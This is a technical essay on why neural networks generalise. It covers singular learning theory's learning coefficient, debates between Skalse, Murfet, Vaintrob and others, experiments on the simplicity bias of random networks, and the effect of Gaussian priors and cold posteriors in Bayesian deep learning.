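Every learner needs such a guess. If every input and output is 0 or 1, three inputs have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions from three inputs to one output. Suppose a learner gives each function a prior probability of 1/256 and then sees the correct outputs for five of the eight combinations. Eight functions still fit, one for each way of filling in the three missing outputs. For each missing output, four of these functions give 0 and four give 1, so the learner gives 0 and 1 a 50% chance each, whatever pattern the first five outputs followed.

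Another learner might give a probability of 1/4 to each of the two constant functions and divide the remaining half evenly among the other 254. If the first five outputs are all 0, this learner gives a 97% probability that the next one is also 0. That prediction is much better if the function is constant and much worse if the next output is 1. Every learner gets exactly half of the missing outputs right on average across the eight ways of filling them in. This is the no-free-lunch argument. A learner can beat guessing on unseen inputs only if its prior suits the functions it meets.

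A singular model can have a prior that is useless in this way. One example is a machine with two weights, a and b, for each of the eight combinations of inputs, where the product ab is the logarithm of the odds that the output is 1. The prior on all sixteen weights is a Gaussian centred on zero, and the labels agree with some fixed function 90% of the time. For each combination, the product must take one particular value, which constrains only one of the two directions in which the weights can vary and so adds 1/2 to λ. The total is 8 × 1/2 = 4, half the value that BIC would use, and Watanabe's theorem gives an excess loss of about 4/n. Yet a learner that has seen only five of the combinations, even a million times each, still predicts the other three at 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the training and test examples come from the same source. If that source produces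 all eight combinations, the learner eventually sees each of them many times and no longer has to predict the output for an unseen one.

### Testing Skalse's polynomial

Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, tried to show that a model can satisfy the theory's assumptions and still favour the wrong functions. His example has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

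The only training example is x = 1 with label 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it, and Skalse considers the constant the more sensible guess. He argues that x⁴ has a lower λ, because more directions around it leave the function unchanged, and that the machine will therefore generalise badly.

His claim about λ is wrong, although x⁴ does have more volume. If the training inputs cover a range of values, the excess loss is zero only when all five coefficients are correct, and close to that point it behaves like the sum of their squared errors. No two coefficients share a weight, so we can find λ for each one separately and add the results. Each contributes 1/2, whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so λ = 5/2 for both functions.

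The functions differ in the multiplicity m, which determines the power of the logarithm in the volume formula. If a product of five weights must be zero, any one of the five can be zero, so the solutions form five surfaces that cross, and m = 5. If the product must be 1, the solutions form smooth surfaces that don't cross, and m = 1.

| Term | Number of weights | m if f(x) = 1 is correct | m if f(x) = x⁴ is correct |
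|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x² | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| constant | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| whole polynomial | 15 | 7 | 11 |

The multiplicity of the whole polynomial is 1 plus the sum of m − 1 over the five terms. As the permitted excess loss ε falls, the volume around x⁴ therefore grows relative to the volume around the constant, roughly like (log 1/ε)⁴. Even at moderate precision, the difference is large: with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, the settings whose coefficients all lie within 0.01 of those of x⁴ have roughly 180 times the volume of the corresponding settings for the constant. Skalse's machine does favour x⁴, but we could not have told this from λ.

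Skalse first published the polynomial with the weights in the opposite order, one for the constant term and five for x⁴. In that version the multiplicities are the other way round, and the constant function has more volume. He reversed the order after a reader objected that 14 weights could vary freely around the constant function. When all 14 are zero, each can vary on its own without changing the function, but they cannot all vary together, so λ is 5/2 in that version too.

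With Skalse's single training example, λ is the same for every function that fits. The example fixes only the sum of the five coefficients. Since θ₁ enters this sum on its own, the loss curves upwards in exactly one direction at every setting that fits, so λ is 1/2 at all of them. The other 14 directions are flat only because there are so few data, and moving along them generally changes the function.

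A reader of Hoogland's essay raised the same problem. A cubic has four coefficients, so three data points leave a line of cubics that fit perfectly but differ everywhere else. A model in which two weights appear only as a sum also has a line of perfect settings, but all of them compute the same function. The training loss is equally flat in both cases. Watanabe avoids this confusion by defining λ in terms of the expected loss on the source of the data, where the wrong cubics do badly. For the same reason, we cannot use λ to predict which cubic a learner will choose when it has only three points.

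Skalse also argues that a learner doing well with unlimited data is unremarkable. The classical theory of capacity already guarantees this. A learner that picks the best-fitting function from a class of capacity d needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the lowest error in the class. A commenter objected that such guarantees are too loose to explain neural networks. The Inception network could fit random labels on 50,000 images, which suggests a capacity of at least 50,000. With d = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 million examples, a hundred times the training set.

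Hoogland gave a similar answer when a reader asked what the theory adds to the classical account. He counts it as a strength that λ depends on the source of the data, whereas classical capacity covers the worst possible labels. He believes that real data have a structure that makes learning possible. He also says that a small sample can reveal the relevant properties, but calls this claim a conjecture and a deep open problem.

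Skalse's remaining technical objection concerns the points where valleys cross, which Hoogland's essay treats as decisive for learning. If the loss is the smaller of |a| and |b|, the best settings form a cross, as they do for a²b². With a uniform prior over the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the central part, where both are within 0.1 of zero, holds about 10% of the volume where the loss is below ε, however small ε becomes. For a²b², the central part holds 42% of that volume at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 69% at ε = 10⁻¹², and its share approaches 100% as ε shrinks further. The crossing therefore comes to dominate only for the smooth loss, a²b², and does so slowly.

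### A model that favours a lookup table

A model with a single weight a is enough to show that λ can rank functions badly. Let

f(x) = (1 − a²)h(x),

where h is a fixed lookup table filled with random numbers. When a = 0 the model outputs the table, and when a is 1 or −1 it outputs zero for every input.

If h is the correct function, the excess loss is proportional to a⁴. The volume of settings with excess loss below ε is then proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If the zero function is correct, the excess loss is proportional to (1 − a²)², which is quadratic near its minima at a = 1 and a = −1, so λ = 1/2. The model is singular and meets the conditions of the theorems, yet h, the random table, has a lower λ than the zero function.

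Suppose every training label is zero and the table contains zeros for those inputs. The table and the zero function then both fit the training data perfectly. The outputs are within 1% of the table when a lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of length 0.2. They are within 1% of zero, measured on the same scale, in two ranges, each about 0.01 long. With a uniform prior, the table therefore has ten times the volume of the zero function, and the training data do not correct this.

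The theorems allow such a model, even though nobody would build one, so they cannot by themselves show that low λ goes with simplicity or good predictions. Skalse thinks that the two probably do go together in neural networks. His explanation relies on evidence that a network's parameter-function map gives simple functions more volume, and he argues that this evidence makes the theory of λ unnecessary.

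### What Murfet conceded

Murfet agreed with much of this. In the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he wrote that an explanation of why neural networks in particular generalise must contain something specific to them. The theory then had only a few such results, mainly values and limits of λ for simple architectures. He added that nobody understood what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". He had met people who believed the theory had solved the problem, and he accepted that its advocates' writing could mislead readers. He saw more promise in using the theory to study sudden changes during training.

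He did maintain that the theory turns the question into a more precise one. For a learner that draws a single setting from the posterior, it gives

expected prediction loss ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is again the lowest achievable loss and ν the singular fluctuation. We can then ask why L₀, λ and ν are all small when neural networks learn from natural data. Skalse accepted that this was a real step, though he expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly.

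This formula can describe how the invented models above fail. Suppose we extend the machine with two weights per combination from three inputs to twenty. It then has 1,048,576 combinations, and λ is about 524,000 whatever function it has to learn. A training set of 50,000 examples covers fewer than 5% of the combinations, so the machine's outputs for the rest are only guesses. The model with one weight has a λ of at most 1/2, but its L₀ is high unless the correct function is close to a multiple of its table. A good network needs a low L₀ and a low λ for the same data, and Murfet did not claim to know why networks achieve both.

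Vaintrob questions whether λ is the right number to explain at realistic values of n. His post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* examines a network with one input, one output and 128 hidden tanh units, where the correct output is always zero. He splits the network's output into a series of components that vary more and more rapidly with the input. These components weaken so quickly that, with any ordinary amount of data, only the first few noticeably affect the loss. The effective λ measured at a finite n is therefore well below its limit, and in his experiment it rises roughly as the square of log n.

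Vaintrob put the limit at 64 and calculated that the effective value would approach it only with astronomical amounts of data. Watanabe and a commenter corrected him, and the exact results for tanh networks given earlier put the limit between 5.5 and 6. If the effective value keeps growing as the square of log n, this correction reduces the logarithm of the required amount of data to less than a third of what he calculated. Vaintrob replied that the underlying problem remained. In this example, a Bayesian learner does better than the limiting λ predicts, so explaining why the limiting λ is small would only partly explain why the network predicts well.

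### Whether the prior matters

A defender of the theory replied to Bushnaq that λ hardly depends on the prior, so the main insight could not be about priors. Bushnaq answered that this requires the prior's density at the best weights to be neither zero nor infinite, which is a strong condition. If every setting of the weights computed a different function, every prior that met this condition would spread its probability too thinly.

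In a polynomial with 1,000 coefficients, each setting of the coefficients gives a different function. Any smooth prior over the coefficients gives the set of all quadratics a probability of exactly zero, because 997 coefficients would have to be exactly zero. Someone who expected simple relationships might want to give quadratics half the prior probability, but the condition rules this out because the density on that set would have to be infinite. λ is the same for all priors that meet the condition partly because the condition excludes priors that favour simple functions this directly.

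The reply does not help with the original question anyway, because if every Gaussian gives the same λ, we cannot use λ to tell which Gaussian is a good starting guess, or whether any of them is.

Skalse made the opposite mistake when he wrote that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that λ depends on the source of the data, the prior and the map. The model with the lookup table supports Forré's point, since its strange values of λ come entirely from the map. A fairer objection is that the theorems take the map as given and don't require it to be good.

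Bushnaq also objected that the derivation depended on the probability that some setting of the weights is exactly right, when nobody expects any setting of a transformer to predict internet text perfectly. He partly withdrew this objection after finding a different argument in Watanabe's book, which compares the learner's averaged predictions with the source of the data. He still objected that the theory does not distinguish between settings that agree on the training source but would behave differently elsewhere.

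### Simplicity relative to the model

Skalse called the theorem a sleight of hand because it shows only that a learner does well relative to its own implicit prior. In the discussion of Skalse's post, Vaintrob agreed that the theorem shows only this but thought it a substantial result, and he defended measuring complexity relative to the loss. He compared the result to the rule that light follows a locally fastest path, which is informative even though that path need not be the simplest one. On this view, the important quantity is how much volume the learner must give up to make its predictions more accurate, which λ measures, and the length of the shortest program for a function has little to do with how a network learns it.

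Skalse answered that we cannot infer good predictions from the shape of the loss without assumptions about the parameter-function map. Skalse and Vaintrob are partly answering different questions. For predicting which function a given Bayesian learner will favour, Vaintrob is right that a complexity measure defined by the model is more relevant than an outside standard of simplicity. But the model with the lookup table also has such a measure, and there it favours random numbers. To explain success on real data, we still need to show that the functions with low complexity for a network are often close to the correct ones.

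Another commenter considered Skalse's polynomial unrepresentative because it has the same symmetries at every setting of its weights. In a neural network, some symmetries exist only where the function is simple. Suppose a network's graph is made of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the join between them can slide along the line without changing the graph, which is impossible if they meet at a corner. Simple graphs therefore have extra directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. The comment is not quite right about the polynomial, whose symmetries also change when a coefficient becomes zero, as the multiplicities show. But it identifies a feature of neural networks that connects volume with simplicity, and Skalse accepted that the connection probably holds for them.

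The same discussion contains a more general argument. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data, and the learner's network has four. The learner can switch one unit off, or split one unit's contribution between two in many proportions, and these choices add free directions. The learner would not have this freedom if the data came from a network that needed all four units. The limit on λ that Nagayasu and Watanabe proved, described earlier, makes this more precise for one type of unit. With one input, one output and a bias (an adjustable constant) for each hidden unit and for the output, the network with three hidden units has 10 parameters. So λ is at most 5, even if the learner's network has thousands of hidden units.

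Skalse asked whether the argument just assumes that the network's inductive bias matches the world. The commenter replied that it assumes something more specific, that small networks are a good model of the processes that produce real data. Unlike Watanabe's general theorems, the argument uses a property of neural networks, but it cannot show that this assumption about the data is true.

Another commenter argued that Skalse's explanation is also incomplete. At most 1,000 functions can each have a volume of 1/1,000 or more, so given a description of the parameter-function map, about ten more bits are enough to specify any one of them. If the map has a short description, then so do the functions with a large volume. This is as true of polynomials as of neural networks, so it cannot explain why networks do better.

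The limit also works in only one direction, since a function with a short description can still have a tiny volume. For instance, a short program with a loop may be hard to express in a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. The commenter concluded that the question to answer is why neural networks give a reasonable volume to so many useful simple functions when other simple maps do not.

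## Experiments on random networks: which functions take up the most volume

We can estimate the volume of a function in a small network by drawing all the weights at random from the prior many times, without any training, and recording which function the network computes each time. The estimate is the share of draws that produce that function.

### Counting functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this for a network with seven binary inputs, one binary output and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. If they all had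 the same volume, ten billion draws would almost certainly all produce different functions.

Some functions came up repeatedly. When we rank the functions by frequency, the function at rank r has a volume of about 1/(89r), so the most common one holds about 1% of the prior and the thousandth about 0.001%. If this rule holds for all the functions, their volumes span 39 orders of magnitude. That is an extrapolation, because the largest sample, ten billion draws, is too small to measure volumes far below 10⁻¹⁰. Gaussian and uniform priors of several widths gave nearly the same curve.

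The researchers also checked whether the common functions were simple. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they used an approximation based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a standard way of shrinking files. The algorithm reads the string and starts a new "word" whenever it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. The complexity K is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A string of 128 zeros has a K of 7, and 64 copies of "01" have a K of 21. In 100 million draws, every function with a large volume had a low K.

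### An upper limit on volume

Camargo and Louis had already derived a bound with Kamaludin Dingle that led them to expect this pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the volume of the function f. The numbers a and b depend on the parameter-function map and the complexity measure, but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the largest volume a function can have.

The bound follows from the counting argument at the end of the previous section, applied to any volume P. Given a description of the map, log₂(1/P) bits are enough to identify a function with volume P. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most log₂(1/P) plus the length of that description and a small constant. Rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1. The description is short for a neural network, because it only has to specify the architecture and the prior. Researchers have to estimate a and b when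 they replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure.

The lookup-table model from the previous section shows why the map must be simple for the bound to be useful. The model gives a large volume to a table of random numbers, but any description of its map has to include that table, which makes b so large that the bound rules nothing out.

The bound does not imply that volumes are unequal, since a learner that gives all 2¹²⁸ functions the same volume also satisfies it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not prove that a map is biased. The bound also fits maps that have nothing to do with learning, such as the one from an RNA molecule's sequence to its folded shape, so the evidence about neural networks comes from the counting.

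A simple function can also fall far below the limit. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a ten-layer network with five inputs. In 100 million draws, the network never produced the equality function, which outputs 1 if the last two inputs are equal and ignores the other three. That sample is too small to show whether the equality function is rarer than the average function, whose volume is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A function that copies the fourth input has the same K, but after training on 16 of the 32 input combinations, the network predicted the copying function well and the equality function less well. In a version with seven inputs and 100 of the 128 combinations used for training, the network learned the equality function well.

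### From volume to error on images

Valle Pérez and colleagues also used volume to limit the error of image classifiers. Let P now be the total volume of all the weight settings that label m training examples correctly, and suppose that a learner draws one of these settings at random, in proportion to the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, its expected error on new ones satisfies

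−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1).

Unlike Watanabe's formula for the prediction error, this holds for a finite number of examples and depends on the prior through P.

With 10,000 training images, P is far too small to measure by counting. The researchers estimated it using the fact that the outputs of very wide networks with random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution on any fixed set of inputs. To check this approximation, they labelled ten images of handwritten digits with ten million random networks, and the frequencies closely matched it. They merged the ten classes of each dataset into two, so guessing gives an error of 50%. The table shows their results for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images.

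| Images | Error after training | Limit from volume |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The limits are loose, but they put the datasets in the right order and rise as the share of random labels grows. Working backwards from 13.4% gives a P of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰ for the digits. A prior that treated all labellings alike would give a far smaller value, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. For CIFAR10, P is about 10⁻²⁸⁷⁵, so the random-network prior suits the CIFAR10 labels much less well. The comparison with trained networks assumes that gradient descent picks functions roughly as a random draw would, an assumption that other experiments have tested.

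### Weakening the bias

These networks favour simple functions and generalise, but some other property could explain why they generalise. One way to test this is to weaken the bias towards simple functions without changing the architecture. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025), using a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and ten layers of 40 tanh units.

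They varied σw, which sets the standard deviation of the Gaussian prior over the weights. If σw is small, the signals stay near zero, where tanh is almost linear, and different inputs become more alike from layer to layer. If σw is large, most units level off at −1 or 1, and small differences between inputs grow until the outputs are unrelated. Physicists call these regimes ordered and chaotic. In an infinitely deep network the border between them is at σw = 1, while in a network of ten layers the change is gradual. The 2023 version of the paper contains a proof that all functions have the same volume in the limit where width, depth and σw all go to infinity, so each label is an independent toss of a fair coin. With ReLUs, changing σw hardly alters the prior over functions.

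With σw = 1, the tanh network had almost the same prior as a ReLU network. The prior still favoured simple functions at σw = 8, where Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest had about 10²⁵ times the average volume. But the average is only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of these functions had a volume of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and there are vastly more complex functions than simple ones.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each of them has a volume proportional to 2^(−K), the two cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. The counts for σw = 1 came close to this. If the volume instead falls only like 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 120 together have about a million times the volume of those of complexity 20. This is why the random networks with σw = 8 computed mostly complex functions, even though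 each simple function had more volume than each complex one.

The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random was wrong half the time on every target. On simple targets, the network with σw = 8 made many more errors than the one with σw = 1. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex ones both did poorly. The network with σw = 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the one with σw = 8 usually learned a more complex one.

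With 64 examples, σw determines whether the network generalises. Watanabe's λ is the same for every Gaussian prior, so it cannot explain this difference.

In another test, the researchers discarded every function whose complexity exceeded a cap. The learner that chose at random had the lowest error when the cap equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as they raised the cap. Raising the cap made little difference for the network with σw = 1, because its prior already meant that it rarely found more complex functions.

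They also tried to predict the outcome of training from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, this is about 0.1% if the function is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, and 5 × 10⁻²⁰ if it is wrong on half of them. To predict how often training finds a function of complexity K, they multiplied the total volume at that complexity by this probability, averaged over the five most accurate functions they knew of with that complexity. The predictions agreed well with the trained networks for both values of σw, several targets, and training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples. Using one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference.

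The calculation requires knowing the target, so it can't forecast results on a real problem. It also predicts only the complexity of the learned function, and many functions share the same complexity. In addition, σw sets both the prior and the starting point of gradient descent. However, a Bayesian calculation for very wide networks gave similar distributions of complexity, so the starting point is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

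The evidence on images is less direct, because the networks were too large for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the calculation with prior and likelihood. They trained networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 images, and the error rose with σw and with the number of layers. For the digits, random networks with a larger σw also changed their label more often when an image changed slightly, a sign of greater complexity.

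### The reviewers' objections

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called a network with seven inputs and 40 units per layer "extremely unrealistic" and wanted the title to claim no more than that setting supported. The researchers replied that their network can express all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, so the puzzle of why networks generalise fully applies to it. After a second round of reports, they added a test with 128 inputs. A normal network again generalised on simple functions but not on complex ones, while networks with a slightly larger σw did not generalise at all. The effect is therefore not limited to networks with seven inputs, but the referee was right that these artificial tasks are far from practical ones.

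Another referee asked whether the theory of infinitely wide networks had already answered the question. That theory predicts the error from how well the target matches the functions that the network learns most easily. The researchers replied that the theory calculates the error but doesn't explain why a network and a task match. Their own result adds that the favoured functions are simple, but it doesn't explain why real tasks should be simple. The referee accepted the reply and recommended publication.

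### Which architectures produce simple functions

The experiments with σw show that a bias towards simple functions is not automatic. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared many architectures with random weights. They gave each network two inputs, so its outputs on a grid of points formed a greyscale picture of the function. They measured how rapidly the picture varied, what order of polynomial was needed to describe it, and how well it compressed.

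| Feature of the network | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| ReLUs and similar units | lower |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | lower |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size | lower |
| More units per layer | none |
| More layers or larger weights | higher, but hardly any effect with ReLUs |
| Multiplying signals by one another | higher |

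Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by ten makes its output ten times larger without changing its shape, whereas doing the same to a tanh unit brings its output closer to a step function. This helps explain why large weights have a much larger effect in tanh networks.

Teney and colleagues also built a network that gives equal weight to slow and rapid variations. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. Among ordinary architectures, those that computed more complex functions with random weights also tended to learn more complex functions in training. This helped on some tasks, such as modular addition.

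There is less evidence about transformers. In the same study, transformers with random weights produced simple sequences. But a transformer combines residual connections and layer normalisation, which lower complexity, with attention, which tends to raise it by multiplying signals together. We cannot infer their combined effect in a large model from the separate effects. Pakman and colleagues describe the skew towards simple functions as a recurring theme of recent research, but none of the experiments described here measures the volumes of individual functions in a transformer of practical size. Counting how often each function appears would not work at that size, because no function would come up twice.

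### Different kinds of simplicity

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent notions of simplicity that researchers use, including how rapidly a function varies, how sensitive it is to small changes in the input, and how many straight pieces it consists of. The Lempel-Ziv measure K depends on the order in which we list the inputs. Mingard and colleagues obtained the same contrast between σw = 1 and σw = 8 when they measured the size of the shortest logical formula, or just the balance of zeros and ones. In most of these experiments the measures rise and fall together, so the results do not show which of them describes the bias best.

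A small test on the five-input network separates two of these measures, sensitivity and K. The output of the copying function changes only when the fourth input changes. The output of the comparison can change when either of the last two inputs does. A third function, parity, reports whether the number of ones is even, so changing any input changes its output. The network did well on copying, worse on the comparison, and worse than guessing on parity. Ranking the functions from least to most sensitive gives the same order, while K is the same for copying and comparison. Three functions are too few to decide between the measures, and Valle Pérez and colleagues also leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

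A bias towards simple functions does not help with every kind of real data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with a curve that they optimised for each of more than 20 datasets. For classifying images, the optimised curve resembled a smoothed ReLU and improved accuracy only slightly. When they trained networks on the same images to output the class as a number, such as 7.0 for a picture of a seven, irregular curves did clearly better than ReLUs, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. Optimised curves also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, where a small change in the input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly.

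On photographs of house numbers, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy depending on their activation function, so the complexity measure did not capture everything that made a prior suitable. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs suit image classification so well because researchers arrived at them by trial and error on such tasks.

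## Experiments that change the Gaussian prior

A network's prior over functions depends on its architecture and the distribution of its weights. Researchers have compared many architectures but seldom question the weight distribution. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) describe independent Gaussian weights as the standard choice in almost every branch of Bayesian deep learning, and find it troubling that researchers usually consider no alternative.

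### Why researchers use a Gaussian

The usual reasons for choosing a Gaussian prior are habit and convenience, which have little to do with the data. The habit comes from gradient descent, which needs initial weights. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, note that engineers often draw these weights from a Gaussian or uniform distribution and adjust the scale of each layer. If the prior is the same Gaussian, a draw from it is an untrained network. A Gaussian is convenient because it is easy to sample and makes the outputs of very wide networks jointly Gaussian, so theorists can calculate with them.

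The Gaussian also corresponds to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers often add to the loss. If each of the d weights has an independent Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, minus the logarithm of the prior density at w is

−log p(w) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) log(2πσ²),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. To find the most probable weights after seeing the data, we minimise the total training loss plus this expression. Its second term is the same for all weights, so only the penalty ‖w‖²/(2σ²) affects the answer. The slope of the penalty with respect to one weight is that weight divided by σ², so each step of gradient descent shrinks every weight by the same small fraction. Strong weight decay corresponds to a narrow Gaussian.

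Weight decay is equivalent to a Gaussian prior only for the single most probable setting of the weights. With a million weights and σ = 1, the prior density is highest where all the weights are zero, but a random draw has a ‖w‖² of about a million and almost never below 990,000. If a weight has no effect on the training loss, weight decay pulls it to zero, while a Bayesian learner still draws it from the full Gaussian prior.

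### How large the prior term is

In Watanabe's formula for the free energy, the prior term belongs to O(1), because it doesn't grow with the number of examples n. It does grow with the number of weights. For a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum at w*, we can write the whole formula out by treating the posterior as a Gaussian around w*:

Fₙ ≈ nL₀ + (d/2) log n + d log σ + ‖w*‖²/(2σ²) + ½ Σ log hᵢ,

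where the hᵢ are the curvatures in the d directions. Making σ ten times larger raises the term d log σ by d log 10, as much as a hundredfold increase in n adds to (d/2) log n. For Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, that is 3.8 million, far more than the 115,000 or so that it could gain over guessing on its training images.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that the prior's influence fades like 1/n, since the learner counts the prior once and every example separately. But 3.8 million spread over 50,000 examples is still 76 per example, compared with a loss of 2.3 for guessing. The d log 10 from the tenfold widening also shrinks only slowly relative to (d/2) log n. With 50,000 examples, (d/2) log n is 5.4 per weight and the widening adds 2.3. Even with a trillion examples,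 the widening adds a sixth as much as (d/2) log n.

A wider Gaussian also reduces ‖w*‖²/(2σ²). The sum of the two terms that contain σ is smallest when σ equals the root mean square of the weights in w*. Making σ ten times larger than that raises the sum by 1.8 per weight, while making it ten times smaller raises the sum by 47 per weight. A prior that is much too narrow is therefore far worse than one that is much too wide, unless other weights fit the data nearly as well.

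Widening the prior can raise the free energy less in a singular model than in a regular one. A tenfold widening divides the prior density at any point by at most 10^d, so it adds at most d log 10 to the free energy. A weight that has no effect on the network's output adds zero, because its prior integrates to one whatever σ is. For a network, the increase is between zero and d log 10, and the learning coefficient λ does not determine its exact value.

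### When the width makes no difference

For ReLU networks without biases, a common kind of classifier, the width of the Gaussian does not affect the volumes if we look only at the labels. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number γ multiplies its output by γ, so multiplying all the weights of one layer by γ multiplies every output of the network by γ. The network chooses the label with the largest output, so the label stays the same.

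Drawing weights from a Gaussian with σ = 10 is equivalent to drawing them from one with σ = 1 and multiplying them all by ten. In a three-layer network, this makes the outputs 1,000 times larger, but every input keeps the same label. Each way of labelling the inputs therefore has the same volume for every σ, even if σ differs between layers. Peleg and Hein use this to explain why the scale of the weights does not affect the accuracy of randomly sampled networks, although it does affect gradient descent. The argument extends to any prior that treats all directions in a layer's weights alike, because only the direction affects the labels.

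The predicted probabilities do change. If the outputs for two labels differ by 0.01, the preferred label has a probability of 50.25%. If the outputs grow by a factor of 1,000, that probability becomes 99.995%. Since the usual loss heavily penalises confident errors, the posterior depends on σ even when the volume of each labelling does not. Biases also break the symmetry, because scaling all the weights and biases by the same factor changes their relative effects. With tanh units, the prior's width can determine whether random networks favour simple functions, as the experiments in the ordered and chaotic regimes showed.

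### Cold posteriors

If a prior and a likelihood correctly describe how the data arise, no other use of the same data gives better predictions on average than the Bayesian posterior. Wenzel and colleagues compared this posterior with versions raised to the power 1/T and rescaled, where T is called the temperature. Setting T = 0.1 counts every example ten times and reduces the variance of a Gaussian prior to a tenth. If a "cold" posterior, with T below 1, predicts better than the ordinary one, with T = 1, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling method.

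The researchers sampled weights with a form of stochastic gradient descent that adds random noise at every step, so the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at a minimum. They did this for ResNet-20, an image network with 20 layers and residual connections, on CIFAR10, and for a text network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The prior was a Gaussian with σ = 1. At T = 1 both networks predicted worse than a single network trained by ordinary gradient descent. The image network did much better below T = 0.1, and the text network did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

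When the data were generated by a network with weights drawn from the prior, T = 1 worked best, as the theory requires. This made a fault in the sampling less likely, and Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior. When they drew ResNet-20 networks from it, each network assigned most of the CIFAR10 images to only a few classes. Cold posteriors also helped more in wider and deeper fully connected networks, as one might expect if the prior term matters more in larger networks. But changing the Gaussian's variance did not remove the effect.

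The tendency of random networks to put most images in a few classes is weak evidence against the prior. In the counting experiments described earlier, the functions with the most volume were also very simple, and networks with that bias generalised well. The random draws show which functions are probable before any data is seen, but not how quickly data can correct those probabilities.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, traced much of the effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. They ran the original code for ResNet-20 with and without it:

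| Training images | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Without augmentation | 86.93% | 85.20% |

With augmentation, the network trains on many versions of each image, but the likelihood counts each image only once. Cooling may partly correct for this by giving each image more weight.

The same researchers then sampled much more thoroughly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. The sampler gives the particle a random push, follows it for thousands of small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the steps. For CIFAR10 they used 512 specialised chips and as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They trained a variant of ResNet-20 on 40,960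 images without augmentation, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5. They ran the sampler three times and kept 240 samples from each run. At T = 1, averaging the predictions within each run gave a mean accuracy of 89.64% across the three runs. A single network trained by gradient descent reached 83.44%, and an average of 50 such networks reached 88.49%.

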